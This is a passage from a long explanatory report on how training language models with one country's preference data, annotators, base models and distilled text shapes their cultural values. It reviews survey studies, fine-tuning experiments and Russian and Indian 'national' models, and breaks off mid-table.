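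For each prompt, participants picked one of four short responses. One was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers instructed the same model to write the other three to express different values, and selected them by hand. Two of these represented opposite ends of a value dimension, and the third was balanced. About 70% of the sets of responses used the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, and the rest concerned individualism or gender roles.

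Zhang and colleagues scored a secular-rational or self-expression choice as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice as 0. They averaged each person's scores on each dimension. In all five countries, these averages centred on the middle of both scales, but many people fell towards each end. The five national distributions looked much alike, and the two dimensions, which separate countries well in the World Values Survey, did not explain differences between countries here.

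The researchers suspect that the everyday prompts explain this. The dimensions are based on survey questions about topics such as God, abortion and national pride, which seldom come up in everyday requests, such as one for a headline for a blog post about Miami.

Some of the spread within countries is probably chance. Each participant saw about seven prompts on each dimension, and the main analysis excluded the cases where they picked the default answer. Americans picked it 61% of the time, so a typical American has about three scored choices per dimension. If people picked at random among the other three responses, averages of three choices would still have a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the mean) of about 0.24. A low score may therefore mean that someone is traditional or that they made three fairly arbitrary picks.

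Leaving out the default answer also hid the clearest difference between the countries. Participants chose the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. It usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so values may explain part of the gap. Language could also explain some of it, because Americans read the original English while most of the others read translations.

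### How much of the variation lies between countries?

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, can be used to compare differences between countries with differences inside them. Suppose preferences run from 0 to 1, two countries of equal size have averages of 0.4 and 0.6, and the standard deviation within each is 0.2. The overall mean is 0.5, and each country's average is 0.1 from it, so the variance between countries is 0.1² = 0.01. The variance within each country is 0.2² = 0.04. The total variance is 0.05, with 20% between the countries and 80% within them. If the scores in each country follow a bell curve, about 31% of people in the lower-scoring country are above the overall mean.

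The same method works for yes-or-no choices. If a share p of people in a country choose an answer, the variance within that country is p(1 − p). The table applies this to the earlier invented example of the job abroad and to the real figures on Llama's default answer, counting each country equally.

| Case | Variance between countries | Variance within countries | Share between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
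| Invented scores, averages of 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.0100 | 0.0400 | 20% |
| Invented advice on the job, 80% and 30% in favour | 0.0625 | 0.1850 | 25% |
| Choice of the default answer, 35% to 61% in five countries | 0.0075 | 0.2424 | 3% |

The 3% is a rough calculation from percentages that Zhang and colleagues published, as they don't report a split themselves. A share this small means that knowing someone's country helps very little in predicting whether they will choose the default answer.

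A small share of the variance can still have a large effect on a model. Most Americans chose the default answer and most Indians didn't. Suppose the same percentages had come from a choice between two answers. Under the RLHF formula given earlier, with β = 0.1 and even starting odds, a model trained on the Americans' choices would give the default answer 99% of the time, and one trained on the Indians' choices would give it 0.2% of the time. Training favours the majority answer, which can differ between countries even when most of the disagreement is within each country.

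Random error also makes the share of variance between countries look smaller than it is. Careless or arbitrary choices add to the variance within a country but mostly cancel out in its average. If error made up half of the within-country variance in the first row, the true between-country share would be 0.01/0.03, or 33%. The 3% figure is especially prone to this problem because it is based on single choices, which also vary with the prompt.

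#### Which studies allow a better estimate

A good estimate needs individual judgements from several countries on the same prompts, and many judgements from each person. Few datasets meet these conditions. HelpSteer2, a widely used preference dataset, at first contained only scores averaged over five annotators, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025). A later version added the individual scores. PRISM has individual ratings, but its participants mostly wrote different prompts.

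The most suitable source is Community Alignment, the preference dataset that Zhang and colleagues released after their survey. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The researchers told annotators to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company or anyone else might want. They had Llama write candidate responses that reflected diverse values, so that annotators had a real choice.

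At least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the median annotator made 67 comparisons. This lets researchers separate a person's lasting preferences from occasional careless choices. Professionals also translated 1,146 ready-made prompts into the annotators' languages, so researchers can match prompts across countries, though a fair comparison also needs matching candidate responses.

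Zhang and colleagues generated the ready-made prompts under instructions to avoid politics, health, hate speech and human rights, among other subjects. This makes the prompts less useful for comparing countries, which may disagree most on these subjects. Annotators could raise them in their own prompts, but then different people are again answering different questions.

Researchers who study values in general have argued for years about whether they vary more within countries or between them. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) describes both sides. Fischer and Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries. Akaliyski and colleagues replied in 2021 that nations are powerful cultural units that influence values more than demographic differences or shared religion do. Both could be right, since most of the variance could lie within countries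 even if nationality explains more of the total than any other single trait, such as age or income.

Wightman and colleagues used the European Social Survey, which interviewed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They measured how closely each person's answers matched those of ten language models. A person's country predicted the match about as well as 15 social traits combined, including education, income, occupation and religion. Country and traits together predicted it much better than either did alone. This measures how much people differ from one another only indirectly, because two people with opposite opinions can be equally far from a model's answer.

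### Offensive, unsafe and impolite text

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Ali, Zhao and colleagues studied agreement about safety among 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant read five responses to prompts about gender and rated each one for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The researchers used an uncensored model so that participants would see a wide range of potentially objectionable answers.

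People who rated the same response disagreed in 85.3% of cases, counting even a 4 and a 5 on the five-point scale as disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a stricter measure, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. For toxicity, alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 within groups such as women, conservatives or Black participants, so people who shared one of these traits still disagreed a good deal.

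Ali and colleagues also found that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did. Their statistical model included country too, but the table of effects covers only gender, age, politics and ethnicity, so the study doesn't show how much Americans and Germans differed.

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues that found disagreement across countries about hate speech. It attributes this partly to different readings of sarcasm and partly to personal biases on divisive topics. The different readings of sarcasm could well be cultural, but personal biases would also divide people within a single country.

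People who share a language can also disagree completely about what suits their culture. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic annotators rated chatbot responses for cultural appropriateness on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers examined the 50 responses with the widest disagreement in the dataset, each of which had received both a 1 and a 5. In almost every case, both annotators explained their rating coherently but applied different criteria, so carelessness was rarely the reason. Arabic is spoken in many countries, so some of the disagreement may still reflect national differences.

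Other annotators have agreed almost perfectly. For *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), three annotators judged each response for safety and for appropriateness in a particular place. Agreement was highest in Bangladesh and Singapore, where alpha ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. The question may have contributed to this, because annotators had to say whether a response respected local norms and taboos, and people can agree on what those are without wanting the same advice for themselves.

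How much people disagree also depends on the text. Annotators for *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, agreed strongly on which texts were safe or harmful but much less on which were "sensitive". This is partly because the researchers also labelled a text "sensitive" when there was no majority. Still, the result is consistent with people disagreeing mostly about borderline cases.

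In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked people in five countries about situations in which a custom conflicts with a personal preference. One scenario sets the Indian custom of waiting for the host before eating against the wish to start while the food is hot. The country where the scene was set had the most influence on whether participants favoured the custom. Participants agreed with each other least when the scene was set in their own country. This may be because outsiders treat a custom as a fixed rule, while locals know how often people ignore it. If so, foreign annotators could teach a model a stricter version of a culture than its own members would, and their high agreement would make the data look more reliable than it is.

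### Who is missing

The people in these studies are easier to reach than most people in their countries. Prolific's workers outside Britain and the United States are mostly in Europe and North America. Kirk and colleagues limited this imbalance by setting quotas in 33 countries, but could set them only where the platform had more than one eligible worker. All 1,500 of their participants spoke English, and 59% were native speakers. The participants included 969 white people, 31 Muslims and 5 Hindus.

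The five countries in Community Alignment don't include China or Russia, whose governments have gone furthest in naming the values that models must follow. China would be hard to add because it restricts foreign surveys. So the dataset best suited to comparing countries can't show how far Chinese or Russian preferences differ from American ones.

YouGov recruits its panels online, so even a sample matched to the population by education and region leaves out people who never use the internet.

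Zhang and colleagues describe further gaps in the released dataset. All annotators needed some English to read the instructions and explain their choices. Of those in India, about 82% had completed a degree or other post-school education, 74% were under 35, and 69% were men. Annotators over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matches each country on age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance it for education.

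Annotators who spoke smaller languages had to work in larger ones. In India, annotators could choose only Hindi or English, although 26% of them were Dravidian, a group whose main languages include Tamil and Telugu. In Brazil, everyone worked in Portuguese, and only 0.3% of the annotators were Indigenous.

These gaps could make countries look more alike than they are. A young graduate in Delhi who reads English and works online may want much the same from a chatbot as a similar graduate in São Paulo, while their grandparents might want very different things from each other.

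## What changes when a model is trained on one country's preferences?

The most direct way to estimate the effect of a national limit on data is to train the same model with the same method on data from different countries. Agarwal and colleagues did this for five countries. Most countries have too few recorded preferences for such an experiment, so the researchers created preference data from survey answers.

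### Turning survey answers into preferences

A survey answer such as "family is very important" can't train a chatbot directly, because DPO needs a prompt and two competing responses. For PLURAL, Agarwal and colleagues drew 100 survey respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. They gave a language model one respondent's demographic details and answers to one group of related questions at a time. Each time, the model wrote five realistic requests for advice, each with one response the person would probably prefer and one they would probably reject. A model then expanded the responses into the style of a chatbot.

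In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred response advises against it and suggests reporting the danger through official channels. The researchers told the models to take sides and avoid sounding neutral.

The result was about 500,000 triplets (a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one), all in English. To check whether the triplets preserved national differences, the researchers trained a simple classifier to guess which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% using the triplets, compared with 20% for random guessing. They also read 50 triplets and found that 98% were faithful to the respondent's answers. Some details were wrong, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

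The weak point is the step from opinion to preference, because no respondent ever saw the chatbot answers.

### Five countries, five models

Agarwal and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, separately on data from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Each run used DPO with the same settings and about 18,000 triplets.

The researchers tested the models on a different framework, GLOBE, because a test on the same survey questions might have shown only that the models could repeat their training data. GLOBE, a study of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies, scores each society on nine dimensions, such as how far it rewards performance or accepts unequal power. Each model answered 900 dilemmas, 100 per dimension. One dilemma is whether to give all employees the same bonus or reward the best performers. GPT-5 Mini scored every answer from 1 to 7. A model's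 error is the gap between its average score on a dimension and the country's GLOBE score, averaged over the nine dimensions.

Training reduced the error for all five countries, by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India) compared with the original Llama. For India, it fell from 1.30 points to 0.94. Telling the original model where the user came from reduced the error by 1.4% to 6.3%, but none of those reductions was statistically significant. The researchers repeated the experiment for Brazil with two Qwen models, without adjusting the training settings to suit Qwen, and the error fell by only 6.7% and 6.0%.

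Some of the improvement came from the survey answers themselves. Training on about 5,000 triplets that models wrote for fictional characters connected with India reduced the error by 7.0%, while training on the same number of survey-based triplets reduced it by 18.1%.

On average, the models came closer to their countries' values on seven of the nine dimensions. The match changed little on gender equality and got worse on humane orientation, which concerns kindness and generosity. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that Llama's existing safety training explains the gender result. To match some countries more closely, a model might have to endorse unequal rights to work for men and women.

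### How much of the change is national?

The five trained models were much alike. On the GLOBE scales, they differed from one another by an average of 0.09 points, which is 18% of the 0.49-point average difference between the real country profiles.

If a model trained on another country's data lies 0.09 points from the Indian model, its error against India's profile is at most 0.94 + 0.09 = 1.03, still 21% below the original Llama's 1.30. Data from Japan or Zimbabwe might therefore have produced most of the improvement that Indian data did. Perhaps all five countries differ from Llama's defaults in similar ways, or perhaps the models that wrote the triplets gave them a common, opinionated style.

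The Indian model's scores still differ from India's by 0.94 points, almost twice the typical difference between any two of the five countries. Some of this gap probably comes from comparing managers' survey answers with a judge model's ratings of chatbot responses.

When a model is tuned to fit one group better, other groups can also become the ones it fits worst. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested the Polish model Bielik on a World Values Survey question about the importance of God. The five demographic groups it matched worst were all American. They fine-tuned Bielik on fewer than 1,200 examples of those groups' answers to other questions, and the mismatch fell by 16.8%. Afterwards, the groups it matched worst were all elderly people in China. A single question can't show how common such shifts are, but few studies of this kind check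 how a model's fit changes for people outside the target group.

### Do people recognise their country?

In a blind test by Agarwal and colleagues, 104 people in India, Brazil and Japan compared answers from the trained and original models. They chose the trained model's answers 66% of the time overall. The rate was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant.

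The evaluators chose the answer more typical of values commonly held in their country. They also chose the answer that better fitted their own values, but the researchers didn't analyse those choices because the samples were too small to represent a population. The two choices can differ, as one Japanese evaluator showed by writing that Japanese society emphasised harmony while they personally cared more about individual expression. Ordinary preference data records what annotators themselves like, so training on it could pull a model away from what is typical of their country.

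The researchers also showed evaluators only dilemmas from the 36 on which the models' automated scores differed most. The models would probably differ less on everyday questions.

### Training on people's own choices

In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used real people's choices from Community Alignment, the dataset from Zhang and colleagues. They translated everything into English and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy. The number of comparisons ranged from about 92,000 for France to 193,000 for India.

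Each model went through supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses and then DPO. For the full version, called PALMs, another model also wrote an explanation of each choice, drawing on psychological theories of personality, culture, values, morality and beliefs about the world. At test time, a PALMs model writes a similar explanation before it answers.

To simulate a population, the researchers gave each model the age, education, ethnicity, gender and political leaning of many people. They scored how closely its answers matched real data on personality, cultural norms, political attitudes and morality, with 1 being a perfect match.

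| Country | Original Llama | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO as well | Full PALMs | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| India | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Brazil | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| France | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Italy | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The full version did best in every country. But in Brazil, France and Italy, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger general model from Google that received only the demographic details, beat the Llama models trained without explanations. In these tests, using a more capable model helped about as much as training on tens of thousands of local preferences.

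Dey and colleagues scored each model only against its own country, so their results can't show whether the Indian model suits India better than the Italian one would. A defender of national data would most want to know this.

Models that matched a population more closely weren't always better at predicting which of two responses a particular person would prefer. A version trained with ordinary explanations, without the psychological theories, was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance and worse than the original Llama at 62%. The full version reached 67%. It also beat Gemini by 69% to 63% on choices by Brazilians in PRISM, but by Agarwal and colleagues' count, PRISM has only one participant from Brazil.

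### One language, 22 countries

A government that saves money by accepting data from neighbouring countries with the same language could miss differences in social norms. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026) presents ArabPref, a dataset on everyday behaviour in all 22 countries of the Arab League. Its preferred answers on alcohol range from strict prohibition in Saudi Arabia and Libya, through drinking in certain venues in Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, to fairly liberal norms in Lebanon. Holding hands in public is acceptable in Lebanon and Tunisian cities, but the preferred answers for Egypt and Syria are to avoid it.

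The researchers gathered descriptions of customs from travel blogs, embassy advice and an existing database. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn these into pairs of preferred and discouraged behaviour, with 15,530 training pairs in English and the same number in Modern Standard Arabic. Forty annotators, nearly all living in the countries concerned, checked the test material. They rejected about 15% of the English candidates, which suggests that a model's unchecked account of a culture contains many mistakes.

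Liang and colleagues pooled training data from all 22 countries, so they didn't produce separate models for countries such as Saudi Arabia and Lebanon. They tested whether the pooled models could tell countries apart, using multiple-choice questions that each ask about a custom in one country. One wrong answer is the opposite behaviour, and up to two others come from elsewhere in the Arab world, so a model that has learned only a general "Arab culture" will often answer incorrectly.

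Training raised the models' response ratings much more than it improved their ability to distinguish countries. For Jais, a model built for Arabic, DPO on ArabPref raised a judge model's average rating of its Arabic responses from 3.54 to 4.31 out of 5, but Jais's score on the Arabic quiz rose only from 39.4% to 40.2%. Qwen 2.5 7B, which is not specialised in Arabic, rose from 57.6% to 58.0% on the same quiz.

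So grouping people by language does hide national differences, and training on pooled data did little to recover them. But ArabPref mostly covers etiquette, and two countries with different rules about alcohol might still agree on how to treat an ageing parent.

### Which stage of training sets the values?

Models can drift towards a country's opinions without anyone intending it. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared four early chat models with their base models, using 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Llama 2 was closer to Nigerian than to American opinion by 2.5 percentage points on their similarity scale, while Llama 2 Chat was closer to American opinion by 3.5 points. Llama 2 was already closer to American opinion than to Jordanian or Chinese opinion, and in the chat model the gap grew from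 0.3 to 4.5 points for Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 for China. The gaps for Germany and Australia did not change significantly. The other chat models followed similar patterns.

Three of the four chat models were trained on preference feedback from GPT-4 rather than people, so annotators' nationality can't directly explain the drift in those models. Ryan and colleagues couldn't tell which training stage caused the drift in Llama 2 Chat, because Meta had not released the intermediate model.

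Ryan and colleagues examined Starling, a model whose developers had published both the chatbot and its reward model. They gave the reward model 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag, and ranked countries by the scores it gave them as answers. For countries covered by a 2017 Gallup poll, the ranking closely matched Americans' opinions, with a correlation of 0.93. Yet the chatbot trained on the reward model's scores largely kept its base model's ranking. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model has little effect on subjects that don't come up in the training prompts. If so, the choice of prompts limits what any country's annotators can teach a model.

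In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) separated the stages by training Llama and Qwen models themselves and saving copies along the way. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models quickly. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the shift in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, its share of neutral answers stayed about the same, but its share of supportive answers rose by 15 points. These shifts matched the datasets, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca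 were supportive. Developers normally use both datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, not to give it views on immigration.

Preference training on two popular datasets then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect as minimal to none, which slightly understates it. Support on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, and by 27 points with SimPO, a method related to DPO. Most other changes they report were about 10 points or less.

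Their explanation is that the preferred and rejected responses in these datasets differ mainly in length, tone and style. To test this, they built 9,453 pairs in which one response supports a position and the other opposes it. On immigration, training on these pairs with DPO raised support by 53 points when the labels favoured support, which the model already leaned towards. When the labels favoured opposition, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards it. SimPO shifted the model 15 points towards support. PPO changed almost nothing, probably because its penalty for moving away from the starting model was too strong. A smaller penalty allowed more movement.

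DPO and RLHF gave very different results here from the same data, although the two are equivalent in theory. The choice of method can therefore matter a great deal in practice.

The PALMs results also suggest that supervised fine-tuning has the larger effect. Without explanations, it produced 73% to 83% of the combined gain from supervised fine-tuning and DPO, depending on the country. But DPO came second, when the easiest gains may already have been made. In PLURAL, supervised fine-tuning preserved 23% of the differences between countries after one pass through the data and 30% after two, while DPO preserved 18%.

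Some evidence comes from a much larger model, Gemini. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind reports in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) that most of the model's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning combined, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team warns against assuming the same of other models, and safety properties differ from national values.

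For lawmakers, this makes the example answers at least as important as the ratings. A rule that covered only comparisons could leave most of a model's values untouched, especially if the paired responses differed only in style. China's mixing rule is broader because it applies to each batch of any kind of fine-tuning data. But a domestic company can generate example answers with a foreign model, or buy answers that one generated, and these may carry the foreign model's values.

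### From small experiments to real laws

A Russian developer seeking "national" status may start from an openly licensed foreign model and train it further at home, much as these researchers did with Llama. But most of the models in the experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and large developers use more data and more stages of training. Strong results on an 8-billion-parameter model show that national data can shift a model's answers, but they don't establish how far it would shift a leading model's answers.

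PLURAL was also unusually favourable data because it consists entirely of personal dilemmas with opposing answers. A company that hired only local annotators would collect many judgements about code, summaries and recipes. Community Alignment is closer to what such a company might gather, although its creators deliberately offered annotators responses with different values. Agarwal and colleagues trained Llama on it using about three times as many examples as in PLURAL for India and almost twice as many for Brazil, but saw only moderate gains for India and none for Brazil. A developer could try to concentrate the national signal by selecting each country's distinctive preferences before training. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) does this with a general reward model for seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel.

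Existing laws also restrict data less than the experiments do. China requires a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data, whereas PLURAL and PALMs use data from one country at a time. Neither tests a range of domestic shares, such as 10% to 90%, so their results can't show how much domestic data a law would have to require before a model's advice began to change.

None of these studies, and no other well-known study, compares a model before and after a legal limit on its data. Such a comparison has only recently become possible, since China's three standards took effect in November 2025 and Russia's law in September 2026. Isolating the law's effect would also be hard, because companies usually change the base model, the data and the training method between releases. In the cleanest test, a developer would train two versions of the same model, one under the legal limit and one without it,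 and let researchers ask both the same questions.

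## Why can a nationally built model keep foreign values?

A law that requires domestic data or local annotators covers only part of what shapes a model. The developer may start from a foreign base model. The annotators may have to choose among responses that all express the same foreign values. Foreign models may have generated some of the training text. The fine-tuning data may also contain too little about local culture, and the reward model may score responses about that culture too poorly, to replace the values the model learned earlier.

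### Starting from a foreign base model

In the earlier example of the job abroad, the starting model recommended taking the job (response X) and staying near the parent (response Y) equally often. Suppose instead that a foreign base model recommends the job only 1% of the time. In country A, 80% of annotators still prefer X. With β = 0.5, training on their choices multiplies the odds of X by 16, from 1:99 to 16:99. The trained model then recommends the job about 14% of the time, compared with 94% in the earlier example.

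| Base model gives X | After training on country A's choices (β = 0.5) | After training on country A's choices (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 99.9999% |
| 10% | 64% | 99.999% |
| 1% | 14% | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 99.9% |

At β = 0.1 the multiplier is about a million, so the starting point hardly matters. Developers usually set β at 0.1 or lower, which suggests that national preferences would nearly always prevail if training ran to completion. But a real run may stop long before X becomes the usual answer, because a model that recommends the job once in a hundred attempts seldom produces an X for the reward model to score.

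Experiments confirm that a model's starting lean can survive further training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used American political parties instead of countries. They chose 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. They used supervised fine-tuning to produce eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B that ranged from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. They then trained each copy again on different mixtures of the two parties' answers.

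DPO on an even mixture left each copy close to its starting lean. The most partisan copies became neutral only when a clear majority of the new examples came from the other party. When the later training included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, some copies didn't become neutral on any mixture. A second round of supervised fine-tuning worked much better, making every copy neutral on a roughly even mixture, whatever its starting lean.

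This suggests that a base model's values are most likely to survive when a developer adds national preferences only through comparisons. But the copies had learned their views in fine-tuning, and views learned in pretraining on a huge collection of text may be harder to replace.

#### Models built for India

Several companies and research groups have built models for Indian users, often by training a foreign model further on Indian languages. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) compared six of these models with six global ones in *Fluent but Foreign*. They asked each model ten World Values Survey questions 100 times and used the answers to place it on the Inglehart–Welzel map of cultural values. When the questions were in English and didn't mention India, the United States was closer to India on the map than any of the Indian models were.

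Telling the models to answer as an average Indian moved the global models about 20% closer to India, but moved the Indian models only 6% closer. Asking in Hindi moved the Indian models 18% closer to India, but also towards the United States.

The researchers also used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. No model leaned significantly towards Indian opinion by default. Sarvam-M, an Indian model with 24 billion parameters, leaned towards American opinion more than Mistral 3.1, the French model it was built on. When asked about military rule, 30% of Indians called it "very good" and 17% "very bad". Sarvam-M exaggerated American opinion, putting 98% of its probability on "very bad", the answer 63% of Americans chose.

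Sarvam-M also did worse than Mistral on etiquette. When told only the country, it answered 35% of questions about Indian etiquette correctly, compared with 61% for Mistral. For example, it judged it acceptable for a dinner guest in India to pass the salt with the left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. In a writing test with Indian participants, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian. When one participant chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival, the model suggested a barbecue.

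Part of the gap between the Indian models and their foreign originals may exist because Mistral's own fine-tuning was better. Agarwal and colleagues compared the Indian models with the foreign developers' finished chat models, although Indian developers often start from the base model instead. A foreign base also can't explain everything, because Krutrim-2, which an Indian company seems to have pretrained from scratch, leaned strongly towards the United States too. The researchers suspect that the main cause is a shortage of text that Indians wrote about their own lives, especially in the pretraining data.

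Developers promote regional models like these as suited to local culture, but they have mostly trained them on local-language text and tested them on language tasks. The results therefore show only that training on local-language text doesn't give a model local values. Fine-tuning on other data can still change a model's values, and PLURAL's survey-based data brought one model closer to India's.

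#### Russian models built on Qwen

Russia's new law lets developers of "national" models use openly licensed foreign components, and most leading developers already do. bne IntelliNews reports that Novaya Gazeta Europe tested five Russian models and concluded that four build on Qwen, from China's Alibaba. The four come from Yandex, T-Bank, the phone company MTS and the online retailer Wildberries. The exception was GigaChat, from the state-run bank Sber, whose developers said China's DeepSeek V3 had inspired it.

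Yandex's documentation supports this finding. It says the company started training its Alice AI LLM from the weights (the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned) of Qwen3-235B, which took about a tenth of the time needed to start from random weights. Whose model the result is remains debatable. According to the Lithuanian outlet Respublica, the head of Sberbank accused Yandex in July 2026 of merely fine-tuning Qwen to make another model, YandexGPT-5, and Yandex denied it.

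In September, Yandex released Alice AI Foundation, an open model with 80 billion parameters that it said it had developed from scratch without foreign components, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» выпустил мощный суверенный ИИ* (2026). A large Russian company can therefore avoid a foreign base model if it is willing to pay for pretraining, but Yandex's claim doesn't establish where the model's training text came from.

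These reports trace the origin of the models' weights but not of their values. A Russian model could have lost most of Qwen's default advice during Yandex's long further training, or kept nearly all of it. To find out, researchers would need to ask the Russian models and the matching Qwen versions the same questions.

Many Russians also use foreign models directly, and rules on Russian developers' training data would not change that. On Yandex's own platform for businesses, Yandex models processed 54% of the text in the first half of 2026, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Qwen processed 21.2%, DeepSeek 13.5% and an open OpenAI model 7.5%. Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026) reports that in December the Kremlin official Boris Rapoport estimated that more than half of Russians who use AI rely on foreign models.

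### Choosing among similar answers

Even a perfectly representative group of annotators can choose only from the responses they are shown. If all the responses give secular advice about grief, someone who wanted a religious answer will pick the best secular one. Their recorded choice then looks the same as that of someone who wanted secular advice.

In the example, if a model recommends the job 1% of the time, only about 4% of sets of four responses will include that advice. Country A's annotators can show that they favour the job only in those sets. In the other 96%, all four responses recommend staying near the parent, so annotators can only show which wording or tone they like.

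Real models are this uniform on some subjects. Alongside their survey in five countries, Zhang and colleagues gave the same everyday prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o compare each response with a balanced one. In English, almost all the models' average scores fell in the quarter of the Inglehart–Welzel map that combines secular-rational and self-expression values. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional or survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

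Only 41% of people had preference scores at least as high as the lowest model score on both scales. This figure may exaggerate the mismatch between people and models, because each person's score rests on a few choices and so varies more by chance than a model's score, which averages many prompts. But chance can't explain why the models all lean the same way.

Sampling from more models, or making each model's word choices more random, doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that higher randomness didn't reliably produce a wider range of values. The request described earlier, which asks one model for four responses that reflect diverse values, did work. It raised the share of sets with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented response from 30% to 53%, although it didn't name any of these values.

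To see whether this helps training, the researchers used prompts from PRISM and simulated annotators with fixed values by having a judge model always pick the response that best fitted one value, such as tradition. They trained two Llama models on these choices, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. With ordinary candidate responses, the trained models beat the untrained ones on the chosen value only about half the time, close to chance, even when the candidates were the original PRISM responses from 21 models. With deliberately varied candidates, they won about 70% to 90% of the time.

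The simulated annotators never changed their values, so human inconsistency can't explain the failure with ordinary candidate responses. Varied candidates helped models learn even the secular-rational values they already favoured, because an annotator can show a preference for secular advice only when there is a less secular response to reject.

The same judge picked the training examples and scored the results, so people might notice a smaller improvement than the scores suggest. Even with the remedy, 47% of the varied sets had no survival-oriented response. When a foreign model writes the "traditional" option, annotators may reject it because they see an outsider's stereotype of their tradition. A national developer could ask local writers for some of the candidates, but this would cost more, and the annotator rules in force don't require it.

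### Learning from text that foreign models wrote

Developers often train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), a method called distillation. This saves money because a strong teacher can answer thousands of questions in a few hours. Developers can also easily use a teacher from another country. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that distillation was an important part of training China's DeepSeek, and that OpenAI alleges ChatGPT was one of the teachers.

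A model trained on another model's answers can pick up its opinions, even when the answers don't state any. Liu and colleagues used pairs of Llama models as teachers, with opposite leanings on party, education or religion. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from one of three ordinary datasets, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then trained three smaller student models from different families on the answers and asked them survey questions. In every combination, the students differed in the same direction as their teachers, even after learning only from mathematics. The size of the difference varied and was smallest for a small Qwen model.

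*Imprinting* (2026) found something similar with attitudes to harm. Student models became more harm-avoiding when their Qwen teacher avoided harm and less so when it accepted harm. Students of the unmodified teacher fell in between. The effect was weaker and less consistent with Mistral teachers.

Both studies deliberately gave the teachers strong leanings, so an ordinary commercial model would probably pass on less. The mathematics result still matters for regulation, because an inspector searching a dataset for foreign opinions would find nothing wrong with solved mathematics problems. China's standard on training data at least asks companies to record which AI service produced the outputs they collect, which would let an inspector trace the teacher.

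Translation can bring foreign text into a model's training data. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developers of three Indian models, Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra, had machine-translated English instruction datasets into Hindi or other Indian languages. The questions, and the idea of a good answer, still come from the English originals. One of the few native sources was a set of about 6,000 Hindi how-to articles.

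### Too little culture in the data, and poor judges of it

Local annotators can do little to change a model's values if most of their work is on topics such as algebra. In *The Culture Funnel* (2026), Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues used a language model to label 5.6 million items from ten datasets for cultural knowledge, social norms, preferences and biases, as well as general references to things such as holidays and food.

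| Dataset | Use in training | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65% |
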